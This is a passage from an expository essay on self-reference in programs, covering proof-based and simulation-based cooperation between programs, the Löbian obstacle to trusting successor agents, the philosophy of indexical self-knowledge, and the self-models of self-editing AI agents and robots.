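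Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when a FairBot with a length limit plays against its mirror image with the same limit, a question that had been open since 2022. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so FairBot must defect and its mirror image must cooperate. The mirror image fails to find a proof that FairBot defects, even though this is true. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

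### Proofs that mislead the agent

Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents that use proofs to compare their own actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider this statement:

> If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

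If the statement were provable, the agent would take the $5 and not the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of the statement would be true. The first half is obviously true, so the whole statement is true if it is provable. The agent's source code is enough to prove this, and by Löb's theorem the statement is then provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

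Every step of the proof is correct, but the agent is wrong to use "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" to judge what would happen if it took the $10. Access to its own text makes the problem worse, because the text connects the proof to the action. The agent that searches the world program for consequences of its own output is vulnerable to the same problem, so a quined self-description isn't enough to make its decisions sensible.

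### Should a program exploit an unconditional cooperator?

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

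For the proof about the program that always defects, PrudentBot may assume that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to prove that FairBot defects against that program, which FairBot does because no proof exists that the program cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the program cooperates. Arithmetic can't rule this out by itself, since it can't prove its own consistency.

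Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's exploitation of unconditional cooperators with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. It might therefore count as a cooperator, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it to others. Oesterheld isn't sure that exploiting cooperators is always right, because an opponent that looks unconditional may be part of a strategy. Its author might have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first one. A player who meets the first program may then be in a test run by the second. This possibility is a good reason to be cautious about exploiting a program that a strategist submitted, but it hardly applies to a virus.

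No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

### Cooperation by simulation

Proof-based programs have a practical drawback. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network. Running such a program is much easier. Oesterheld's repair keeps the simulation but gives it a chance to stop at every level:

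```
with probability e, cooperate
otherwise, run the opponent's program on my text
and make the same move
```

Suppose two of these programs play each other with *e* = 0.05. The first has a 1 in 20 chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the second, which follows the same rule and may run the first again. The chain has 20 levels on average, the original program and 19 simulations. About 36% of chains have more than 20 levels, and 0.6% have more than 100. Every chain ends with a program that cooperates, and each program above it copies the move, so both players cooperate however long the chain is.

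The average of 20 follows from the running-time equation for a program that simulates itself. If each level spends *a* steps of its own and runs the next level 95% of the time, the average running time satisfies *T* = *a* + 0.95*T*, so *T* = 20*a*. This assumes that the programs run each other directly. If each level instead ran the next through an interpreter that slowed it down tenfold, the equation would be *T* = *a* + 9.5*T*, which has no positive solution. The chain would still end with probability 1, but its average running time would be infinite because the rare long chains would take so long to run.

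An opponent gains nothing by defecting. Suppose it cooperates with probability *q* when it receives our program's text. Our program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*, and the opponent's average score is

> 3(0.05 + 0.95*q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1.15 + 1.85*q*.

The opponent's payoff is highest when *q* is 1, so it does best by always cooperating, which gets it 3. An opponent that always defects gets 1.15, slightly more than the 1 it would get against FairBot, because our program sometimes cooperates without checking the opponent first.

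Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. Here the rounds take place inside the simulation, and each player makes only one real move. A smaller *e* gives defectors less but makes the chain longer. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise two programs of this kind and work out the result without running the chain.

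The two repairs also work together. One simple proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it plays Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, this statement is easy to prove, so both programs cooperate. Two copies of the proof-based program also cooperate, and the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem because the statement then has the form "if P, then P".

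### Simulation with three or more players

With three players, the simple version may never finish running. If each program simulates both others with probability 0.95, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number can grow without end. A program could pick one opponent at random to simulate, but if it saw that opponent defect, it couldn't tell whether the opponent had defected first or was punishing the third player.

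Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing the depth of simulation in advance. All the programs read the same random sequence of numbers, and each counts how many come before the first number below *e*. If the count is 0, the program moves at once. Otherwise it simulates every player at each smaller count by deleting numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it to the simulated programs. Those programs do the same, so every branch reaches 0. The program can then check the whole history of simulated moves to see who defected first.

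Many of these simulations are identical, and repeating them can make the average running time infinite. If the computer stores each result and reuses it, the average becomes finite. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, programs of this kind can reach any combination of average scores that the players could achieve together, as long as each player scores more than the others could limit them to.

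Without a shared random sequence, this is no longer true of every game. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and is written so that a rival's simulations show it defecting either every time or never. Each rival then detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other rival and of what the program actually does. Both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16, and the defector averages 10.75. If the rivals punish by defecting instead, the defector still averages more than 10. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can reach everything that Tennenholtz's method of comparing texts can.

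### Trusting a successor

In all these games, a program uses its source code to reason about what it or its opponent will do. An agent that wants to replace itself with an improved version faces a harder question, because it must decide in advance whether to rely on that version's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study this question in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using an agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust suggests other actions, and the agent takes one only if it comes with a valid proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default.

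Suppose an agent is deciding whether to install a successor with the same design. The agent can read the successor's whole program and prove that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that doing so is at least as good. To conclude that the successor's actions will be at least as good, the agent also needs the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms as the agent, the agent cannot consistently prove this principle. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P could prove every P, including "0 = 1".

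This is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent can check a proof it has already seen and accept the conclusion, but it can't approve in advance the proofs that its successor has yet to find. The problem arises even if the agent leaves its program unchanged, because the agent that acts at the next step is then a successor with the same axioms.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove that a rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine has to compare each rewrite with carrying on as it is. It can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, and if they weren't, it could "prove" anything and might later adopt any plan, including the best one. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

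Adding the missing principle as an axiom, so that the agent trusts its successors, can lead the agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting does no harm. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

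An agent with ordinary axioms can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox, and any way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox. The problem isn't limited to formal proofs, since Fallenstein and Soares report that a system that uses probabilities to avoid the obstacle runs into almost the same paradox.

One partial solution is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T0 be a standard theory, let T1 be T0 plus the principle that everything T0 proves is true, and so on up to T7. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because it only has to trust T6, not its own theory. But after seven replacements, the current agent uses T0 and cannot approve another successor.

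Fallenstein found a more promising series, an endless one in which each theory trusts the *next*. All the theories prove only true statements, so none can prove that somebody will press a button that nobody ever presses. Each theory trusts the next only on statements that we could refute by checking a limited stretch of time, such as "the AI never destroys the world". This covers many safety requirements, but not claims that something will eventually happen, which no limited check could refute. Researchers are still looking for designs that would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* calls this property "tiling" and recommends studying it even for systems that we think can't modify themselves, in case we are wrong.

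Another online commenter proposed using the agent's own description to get around part of the obstacle. When the agent considers what would happen if its program followed a certain rule, it also considers what would happen if every exact copy followed that rule, since the copies run the same program. It can therefore decide whether to make a copy by working out the consequences of each rule, without first proving that the copy's reasoning is sound. But this works only for successors that the agent can prove equivalent to itself, and self-improvement requires a successor that behaves differently.

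## Does a program that has its own description know that it is the one described?

An agent that reasons about all its exact copies at once doesn't need to know which copy it is. People usually know which person they are, but a program with its own description may not know anything similar. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can have a correct description of itself, but not that the program could have found this description by examining itself, or that it can recognise the program described as itself.

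### Supplied and discovered descriptions

According to Calude and colleagues, von Neumann realised that a system might get a description of itself in two ways. A "passive" description comes from outside, from what they call a God-like agent or oracle. The system produces an "active" one by inspecting itself. A quine's description is passive in this sense, because the programmer writes the template and Python only fills in the gap.

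Svozil makes a similar distinction. He proves that a universal system can contain a complete theory of itself, but he calls how the system could *obtain* the theory "an altogether different issue", because no program can solve the rule inference problem of working out a machine's rule from its behaviour.

Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and so far it has printed a million 0s. Its rule might be "always print 0" or "print a million 0s, then 1s". However long we watch, some rules of the second kind will still fit. An easier test lets an observer guess a program after each digit and revise the guess as often as needed. The observer succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on a correct program, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Mark Gold studied tests of this kind in a 1967 paper that Svozil cites.

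No guessing program passes even this test for every computable sequence. If one did, we could use it to build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Start with a single 0 and note the current guess.
2. Consider two ways to continue, with 0 and then 0s forever, or with 1 and then 0s forever. The guess is one program, so it is wrong about at least one of these continuations.
3. On that continuation, the guess must change at some point, because we supposed that the guesser always succeeds. Try longer and longer stretches of both continuations until the guess changes, then add that stretch to the sequence.
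4. Go back to step 2.

A program can compute this sequence by running the guesser, yet the guesses never settle on it.

A machine that knew only its own past outputs would face the same problem. Even if it correctly guessed the rule behind them, it would still lack its exact code, which a quine has. The instructions `print(x+x)` and `print(2*x)` display the same result for every whole number *x*, so the machine couldn't tell from its output which one it contains.

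Calude and colleagues also mention computational complementarity, which means that finding out one thing about a machine may prevent us from finding out another. For example, a box might have two hidden bits and two buttons. Each button displays a different bit and then resets both to 0, so we can find out either bit but not both.

These limits are less severe than they sound. If we know that a machine has only eight bits of memory and receives no input, we can predict all its later outputs from the first 512. And a program that can open its own file, like Case's robot at the mirror, doesn't have to infer anything from its own behaviour.

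People don't start out with a description of themselves. Bensinger notes in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Scientists found neurons by opening the heads of people who looked like them and examining the brains under a microscope. They then had to infer that a similar organ in their own heads was doing their thinking. Even a complete description of neurons doesn't include the conclusion "that's what I am".

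### The shopper with the torn sack

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) describes how Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter. Perry finally realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

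Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He then came to believe "I am making a mess". "I" is an *indexical*, a word like "here" or "now" that refers to different things depending on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls it essential because no other description of him explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". "The only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" needs the same addition, and it might not fit him, since he could have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store.

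Seeing himself wouldn't have been enough either. If Perry had mistaken his reflection in a mirror for another shopper, he could have pointed at it and correctly said "he is making a mess", but he would then have walked faster to catch up with that shopper.

Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their own carts. But each of them believes something about a different person. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

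David Lewis, drawing on an earlier paper of Perry's, proposed a different solution. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) treats every belief as the ascription of a property to oneself. People who believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribe to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. The shopper ascribes to himself the property of making a mess.

Lewis borrows Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He learns more and more about the world from these books, but none has a map with a dot marked "location of this map". Lewis adds a harder case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which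 god he is, and there is no further fact about the world that he could learn to find out.

Holton (2005) points out that Lewis puts the "self" in the act of ascribing, not in the property. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) adds that Lewis has to treat this act as basic. It can't be the same as ascribing a property to someone who happens to be oneself, since Perry was already doing that while he followed the trail.

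In a remark quoted by Calude and colleagues, Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that no mischievous person would ever learn it, because such a person could act so as to make it false. This assumes that the person would know the theory was about him. If it were filed under a number instead of his name, he could read a complete theory of his own behaviour and have no urge to defy it.

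Some philosophers think there is no special problem here. Cappelen and Dever wrote in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's answer to them "devastating", and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) Perry still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979. Whoever is right about language, the shopper's behaviour did change, and we can ask what would produce a similar change in a program.

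### What the self-recognising program recognises

The 57-character program from the section on Kleene's theorem prints True for its own text and False for everything else. Here is another program, of 75 characters:

```
print(input()=="s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(input()==t)';t=s%s;print(input()==t)")
```

This program stores the 57-character text and compares its input with that text. The two programs print the same output for any input, but only one of them recognises its own text.

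Kleene's theorem makes this general, because the program *e* that uses its own text always gives the same output as a program *p* that receives that text as input. So a program's output can't show that it treats a text as its own.

Perry's discovery changed what he did to his own cart, so a better test is whether information about a machine changes what the machine does to itself. A phone that dims its screen when its battery falls to 10% passes an easy version of this test. Its memory holds the number 10 with no name or symbol for "I" attached. The number is about this phone because it comes from this phone's battery and controls this phone's screen. As in Lewis's account, the "self" is in how the phone uses the information.

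Suppose an office computer sends every phone a table of battery levels by serial number. Phone 4471 receives the table, and the row for 4471 shows 10%. The phone has correct information about itself, but it won't dim its screen unless something connects that row to the screen. A stored serial number and a rule for using the matching row would be enough. They would play the same role for the phone as "I am John Perry" plays for Perry.

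Kleene's theorem lets a programmer build in a connection of this kind. Suppose a program *p* searches the text it receives for the word `while` and, if it finds the word, sets a timer to switch off the computer running *p*. The theorem supplies a program *e* that does the same with its own text, as a precaution against its own loops. If we give the text of *e* to *p*, *p* sets the timer on its own computer because of a loop in a different program. In effect, *p* treats any text it receives as its own. So does *e* with the text it searches, and it is correct only because we built it to search its own text.

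Whether *e* knows anything about itself depends partly on what knowledge is. Szangolies (2021), in *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality*, warns against inferring knowledge from a program's reports about itself. Making a program print "Socrates is mortal" doesn't create anyone who believes it. He writes that "the production of signs is not the production of meanings". On this view, having its own source code doesn't give a program self-knowledge.

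This argument is convincing for programs that only print, but less so for a program that acts on itself, if we follow Perry and classify beliefs by the actions they lead to. By that standard, *e* has a very small piece of self-knowledge. Those who think that no mechanism can have beliefs will disagree, but they would also deny that the program knows anything about Socrates, so their objection isn't specific to self-knowledge.

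Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that if thinking is computation with inner symbols, no thought can be indexical in either of the two senses he distinguishes. Even if he is right, the phone can still manage its battery, because doing so doesn't require a symbol that means "I".

A larger difference between *e* and a person is that *e* has one fixed connection between its text and its timer and can't make new ones. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) discusses a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. He might read about the hero without recognising himself, though he could still scratch his own nose. If he later found out that he was the hero, he could apply everything he had read to himself, from his age to his home address.

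### Two copies with one description

Suppose two identical computers, in rooms 1 and 2, run the same program. The program can obtain its own text and has complete plans of both rooms, including the computers. We ask each computer which room it is in. Because they run the same program, they must give the same answer if they receive the same input, so at least one will be wrong. No improvement to the program can change that. If each computer guessed by flipping a coin, both would be right a quarter of the time.

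Time raises the same difficulty. In one of Perry's examples, a professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he believes that it starts *now*. A computer with a complete list of its own states at every step would still have to determine which step it had reached. If it were in exactly the same state at steps 3 and 259, it would give the same answer both times.

These computers lack what Bensinger calls a *bridge hypothesis*, which links the data an agent receives to places in its model of the world. The agent Cai, for example, sees colours but models the world as a grid of tiles. It might suppose that black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, and that the colours come in turn from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

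An agent has to consider its bridge hypothesis and its theory of the world together. Cai could instead suppose that grey tiles to the north look cyan, as black ones do. This makes the bridge more complicated but allows much simpler laws of physics. Both hypotheses fit Cai's data so far, though they predict different colours later. Bensinger warns that an agent willing to accept any bridge, however complicated, could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot.

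Suppose we paint room 1 red and room 2 blue and give each computer a camera. A computer that receives a red picture can then conclude that it is in room 1, provided it has a bridge hypothesis that links its input to the camera attached to it. The computer can't learn which picture it is receiving from the plans, which show the colours of both rooms, or from the program's text, which is the same in both.

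An agent might also discover by experiment which object it is. One reader of the post suggested that AIXI could flip a bit in a laptop, notice that its view turned blue, and conclude that it was the laptop. The reply was that AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that output strings of digits. A version of AIXI that a computer could run might notice that changes in the laptop correlate with changes in its data, but it still couldn't represent the thought "this laptop is me". It also couldn't predict its own destruction, because being destroyed isn't a string of digits.

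The agent that searches for proofs about a world program doesn't need an explicit bridge hypothesis, because it chooses one rule for all its copies, such as "if the picture is red, shut the valve; if it is blue, do nothing". One rule is enough for many practical purposes, since copies with different inputs can act differently, and no method could reliably make copies with the same input do different things.

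But the bridge is needed again if the designers state the goal in terms of what the agent perceives. A reader suggested that an agent meant to make paperclips could aim for a high count from a part of itself that perceives them. The reply was that this goal would need a mathematical model of how the agent gets its perceptions, including what happens when someone copies the perceiving part.

### Can von Neumann's construction stop the homunculus regress?

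Theories that explain thought by inner pictures face a similar regress. If a man sees an apple by having a picture of it in his head, something has to look at the picture. If this inner viewer, or *homunculus*, needs a picture too, there must be another viewer, and so on. One way to stop the regress is to let the picture be its own viewer. But then it seems the picture has to show itself showing itself, which brings back the containment objection.

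Szangolies uses von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton to avoid both regresses. He imagines mental states as patterns in the brain that build their successors from a blueprint. The senses alter the blueprint, so the next pattern carries information about, say, an apple on the table. That pattern then uses its own blueprint to prove which action will get it food. The pattern is both the representation and its user, and it avoids the second regress the way a quine does.

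But Szangolies finds that a regress returns when a pattern has to approve its successor. Because of the Löbian obstacle, each pattern would need stronger axioms than the one it builds. He also argues that no computation could provide the missing starting point, because what a device computes depends on how we interpret it. His example is a box with four switches and three lamps. If "up" and "lit" stand for 1, the box adds two numbers between 0 and 3. If they stand for 0, it gives the sum plus 1. A program that interpreted the box would also have to be interpreted.

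Szangolies stops the regress with what he calls intrinsic properties, which no theory or computation can capture and which he identifies with the qualities of conscious experience. He argues that a pattern can have a belief without proving that it has it, just as a car can be red without proving that it is red.

The comparison with the car is good, but it works just as well without intrinsic properties. Von Neumann's constructor follows a blueprint because of how its parts work, without needing a picture of the blueprint first. The phone's battery monitor responds to the number 10 in the same way. A regress of viewers ends at the first stage that acts on a representation without making another, and ordinary mechanisms do this all the time.

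Connections to the world can also help settle what a device computes. Suppose the switches of Szangolies's box go up when someone inserts stacks of two coins or one coin, and the lamps release four, two and one coins. The box then pays out as many coins as it receives, whichever symbols we use for its switches.

Intrinsic properties don't solve the problem of trusting a successor either. The original rule was to act only with a proof. If a true belief is enough without a proof, the pattern is no longer following that rule, and Szangolies doesn't explain how truths it can't prove would lead it to approve good successors and reject bad ones.

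### Kampis on complete self-reference

Kampis claims in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* that no computable model can achieve complete self-reference. He considers "This sentence is false" only partly self-referential, because "sentence" and "false" get their meanings from elsewhere. A completely self-referential system would define all its own terms. Kampis compares such a system to English as a Martian would find it, with every word explained in more English, so that the Martian could never begin to understand it without some first translation from outside.

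He argues that programs always depend on something they don't define, as a quine depends on its interpreter. Even a Lisp program that could rewrite its own text, its interpreter and the operating system would still run on a processor chip that works the way its makers built it.

None of this contradicts Kleene's theorem, which takes a programming language as given. Kampis himself explains how to produce partial self-reference in two steps: "The next sentence is KLXPUZ127. KLXPUZ127 is false." The first sentence names the second, which uses that name. Neither step is circular, and we learn only afterwards that the second sentence refers to itself.

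Kampis believes that living things can go further than programs. Some viruses have stretches of DNA that a cell can read in more than one way to make different proteins. New molecules can change how the cell reads old ones, so nobody can list all the possible readings in advance. Kampis expects the objection that a Turing machine could simulate this if we gave it enough readings. He replies that an algorithm has only a limited set of readings, and we could always add another to any fixed list.

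But a process with unlimited possibilities can still be computable. A short program can print the whole numbers without storing a list of them. Similarly, a program that simulated the chemistry of a cell could produce new readings as new molecules formed. To rule this out, Kampis would have to show that the laws of chemistry aren't computable, which doesn't follow from the fact that we can always add another reaction.

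Kampis could reply that the simulation's self-modification is incomplete because it never changes the laws it follows. But a virus can't change the laws of chemistry either. If complete self-reference requires a system to define the laws it runs on, neither viruses nor programs have it. If it doesn't, Kampis has given no reason why a program couldn't do what a virus does.

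## What kind of self-model do present AI systems have?

Some AI systems rewrite their own program files. Others learn the shape of their own bodies, or answer questions about what is going on inside them. These abilities involve different kinds of self-model. A *low-level description* determines exactly what a system does, as the text of a Python program does for a given interpreter. A *predictive self-model* is a learned approximation that a system uses to predict its own behaviour, such as where its hand will be when its elbow bends. A *self-report* is a statement that a system makes about itself in words.

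The regress objection applies only to complete low-level descriptions. Predictive self-models and self-reports can leave things out, but they can also be wrong, so we need to ask how accurate they are and where that accuracy comes from.

### Can a language model read its own weights?

A large language model's description consists of its weights and a much shorter program for using them. The weights stay the same while the model is in use, but its state changes. The state includes the text so far and the *activations*, the numbers the model computes from that text.

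Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 140 gigabytes in total. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If there are 65,536 different tokens, each token can encode one weight, so writing out all the weights would take 70 billion tokens. A model that can read a million tokens at a time would see only 1/70,000 of its weights at once. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also point out this mismatch, and add that there is no established evidence that today's models have access to their own weights or control over them.

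Even a model small enough to read all its weights wouldn't automatically have access to them. To produce a token, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. The weights therefore affect every output, but they aren't part of the text the model reads.

People can give a model access to its weights by letting it run commands on a computer that holds its weight file. The model can then count its weights, or look up or change the millionth one, without reading the whole file at once. We could also avoid using the file by applying the quine method to the model and its software together, but that would require two copies of the weights, totaling 280 gigabytes.

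Access to its own weights wouldn't be enough for a model to learn much about itself. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. If it wrote these out at one operation per token, it would need about 140 billion tokens to predict a single token of its own output, and running a second copy of itself would be far quicker.

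### Networks trained to output their own weights

A neural network can also output its weights directly. The simplest example has one weight *w* and multiplies its input by *w*, so it outputs *w* when the input is 1. With several layers this becomes difficult, because each output depends on many weights. Training the network to output its weights also changes the weights it has to output. The solution is a fixed point, a set of weights that makes the network output those same weights.

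In 2018 Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson trained neural networks to reproduce their own weights and called them neural network quines. When they also trained such a network to recognise handwritten digits, it became worse at reproducing its weights as it became better at recognising digits.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a network's description of its own weights can only be approximate, because weights are numbers rather than symbols, and that the errors will build up if the network keeps using its own description. This may be true of trained networks, but it doesn't follow from the use of numbers. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, and a computer can copy it exactly. Errors also don't always build up. An error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 if a round of copying halves it, and grows to 0.2 if the round doubles it.

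### Agents that edit their own program files

AI developers commonly use *agent* to mean a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools. The program is usually short enough for the model to read and rewrite. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that starts with one such agent, whose Python program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

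1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well on programming tests and have had few offspring.
2. The agent analyses the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs, stayed the same. The improvements came from changes to the program around it, such as better editing tools.

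Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that a rewrite is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use tests instead, because such proofs are impossible in practice for their agents. Testing also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system doesn't have to prove anything about its successor's reasoning. But a test gives evidence only about the tasks it contains.

The agents could not change the fixed piece of code that set out how the model should analyse the test records and propose an improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that adding a higher-level agent to improve this step would lead to "an infinite regress of meta-levels", since that agent would need another to improve it. The paper instead combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the improvements in one program, and lets the improving part edit the whole program, including itself.

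| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can rewrite | Its prompts, tools and ways of working | The same, and the procedure for proposing improvements |
| What stays fixed | The language model, the tests, the step that proposes improvements, the choice of parents | The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

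This regress is about who improves the improver, and it ends for much the same reason as von Neumann's. His copier can duplicate any blueprint, including its own, and an editor that works on any file can edit its own code. Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and much better outside programming, for example at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say these results don't yet show unlimited or accelerating improvement. They also accept that every real system has a fixed boundary somewhere, even if only in its hardware and objective.

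None of these agents needs a quine, because they can read their program text from a file, much as Case's robot uses a mirror. The first hyperagent's instruction was only to "modify any part of the codebase at" a given location, and it didn't mention that the code was the agent's own. If the location had been a different agent's folder, the hyperagent would have edited that agent instead. As with the phone and its table of battery levels, the information is about the agent itself because of a connection that somebody set up outside the text.

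Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested what this connection contributes by having the original agent make all the changes to later ones, so that no agent edited itself. The agents then improved little or not at all. This is evidence that using improved agents to make further improvements helped, but not that the agents recognised the code as their own.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point.

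The description all these agents edit is only a small part of what determines their behaviour. If an agent's program files take up 100 kilobytes and its language model has 140 gigabytes of weights, the files are less than a millionth of the total. The agent can read every line of its program and still not know why the model prefers one edit to another.

### Robots that learn their own shape

Most work on predictive self-models concerns robots. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by moving its joints and measuring how its body tilted. After they removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and used it to find a new way to walk. Case cites this experiment to show that self-simulation can be practical.

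Researchers have since moved from tilt sensors to cameras. By 2022 a robot with four joints could learn its overall shape from images that included depth. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a robot self-model as a general-purpose representation of the robot's shape and structure that the robot can acquire at any time without human help.

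A robot that learns about its own body from camera images must first identify which body in them is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that does this without labels in a scene with people and other robots. The robot compares 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing with the shape of each body in view, and selects the body that matches. It then uses the images of that body to learn which points in space its body will occupy in any pose, so that it can reach for things without collisions.

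This amounts to a bridge hypothesis in Bensinger's sense, since it links the robot's readings from its own joints to one of the objects it sees. It has the same limit as the two computers with the same input. If an identical robot nearby held the same pose and faced the same way, the robot couldn't tell the two apart by shape alone.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can match a robot's appearance in images without getting its joints right. Their method uses images to find which parts move together, and a few measured positions of the robot's hand to locate the axis of each joint. On a real six-joint arm, the learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a nominal model of the arm, even after calibration.

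So a learned self-model can be more accurate than an engineer's specification, which describes the arm as designed and not as built.

### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

A robot's self-model predicts movements. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Bill Hibbard designed an agent whose self-model predicts how well the agent's actions will turn out, even if the agent changes. This is difficult when the agent is deciding whether to get a faster computer, because it can't simulate the faster computer on the slow one quickly enough to keep up with events in the world.

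Hibbard's agent learns from its record instead. For each past action, it adds up the utility (a measure of how well things went) it has received since then, giving later steps less weight. It then scales up the sum to estimate the total if things continued in the same way forever. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the utilities since an action are 1, 0 and 1. The sum is 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The first three steps carry 0.875 of the weight of an endless series, so the agent records 1.25/0.875, or about 1.43, as the value of that action.

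The agent treats these values as further observations and looks for a program that predicts them along with everything else it observes. It uses this program to choose the next action that is likely to get the highest value. It doesn't simulate its later choices, so it never has to simulate itself simulating itself. It also doesn't need to assume that its design will stay the same. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength depends on how many moves ahead they search. Once we know how search depth affects strength, we can estimate how strong an improved program will be before building it.

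Another circle could appear because Hibbard wants the agent's utility to depend on its model of the world, but the model includes the recorded values, which depend on the utility. He breaks the circle by calculating the utility from the agent's model at an earlier step. The self-model is therefore always slightly out of date, like the descriptions that Wolpert's computer produces.

This method can predict the effects of a change only to the extent that the change resembles past ones. An agent that has doubled its memory three times can extrapolate to a fourth doubling, but it has little evidence about a change unlike any before.

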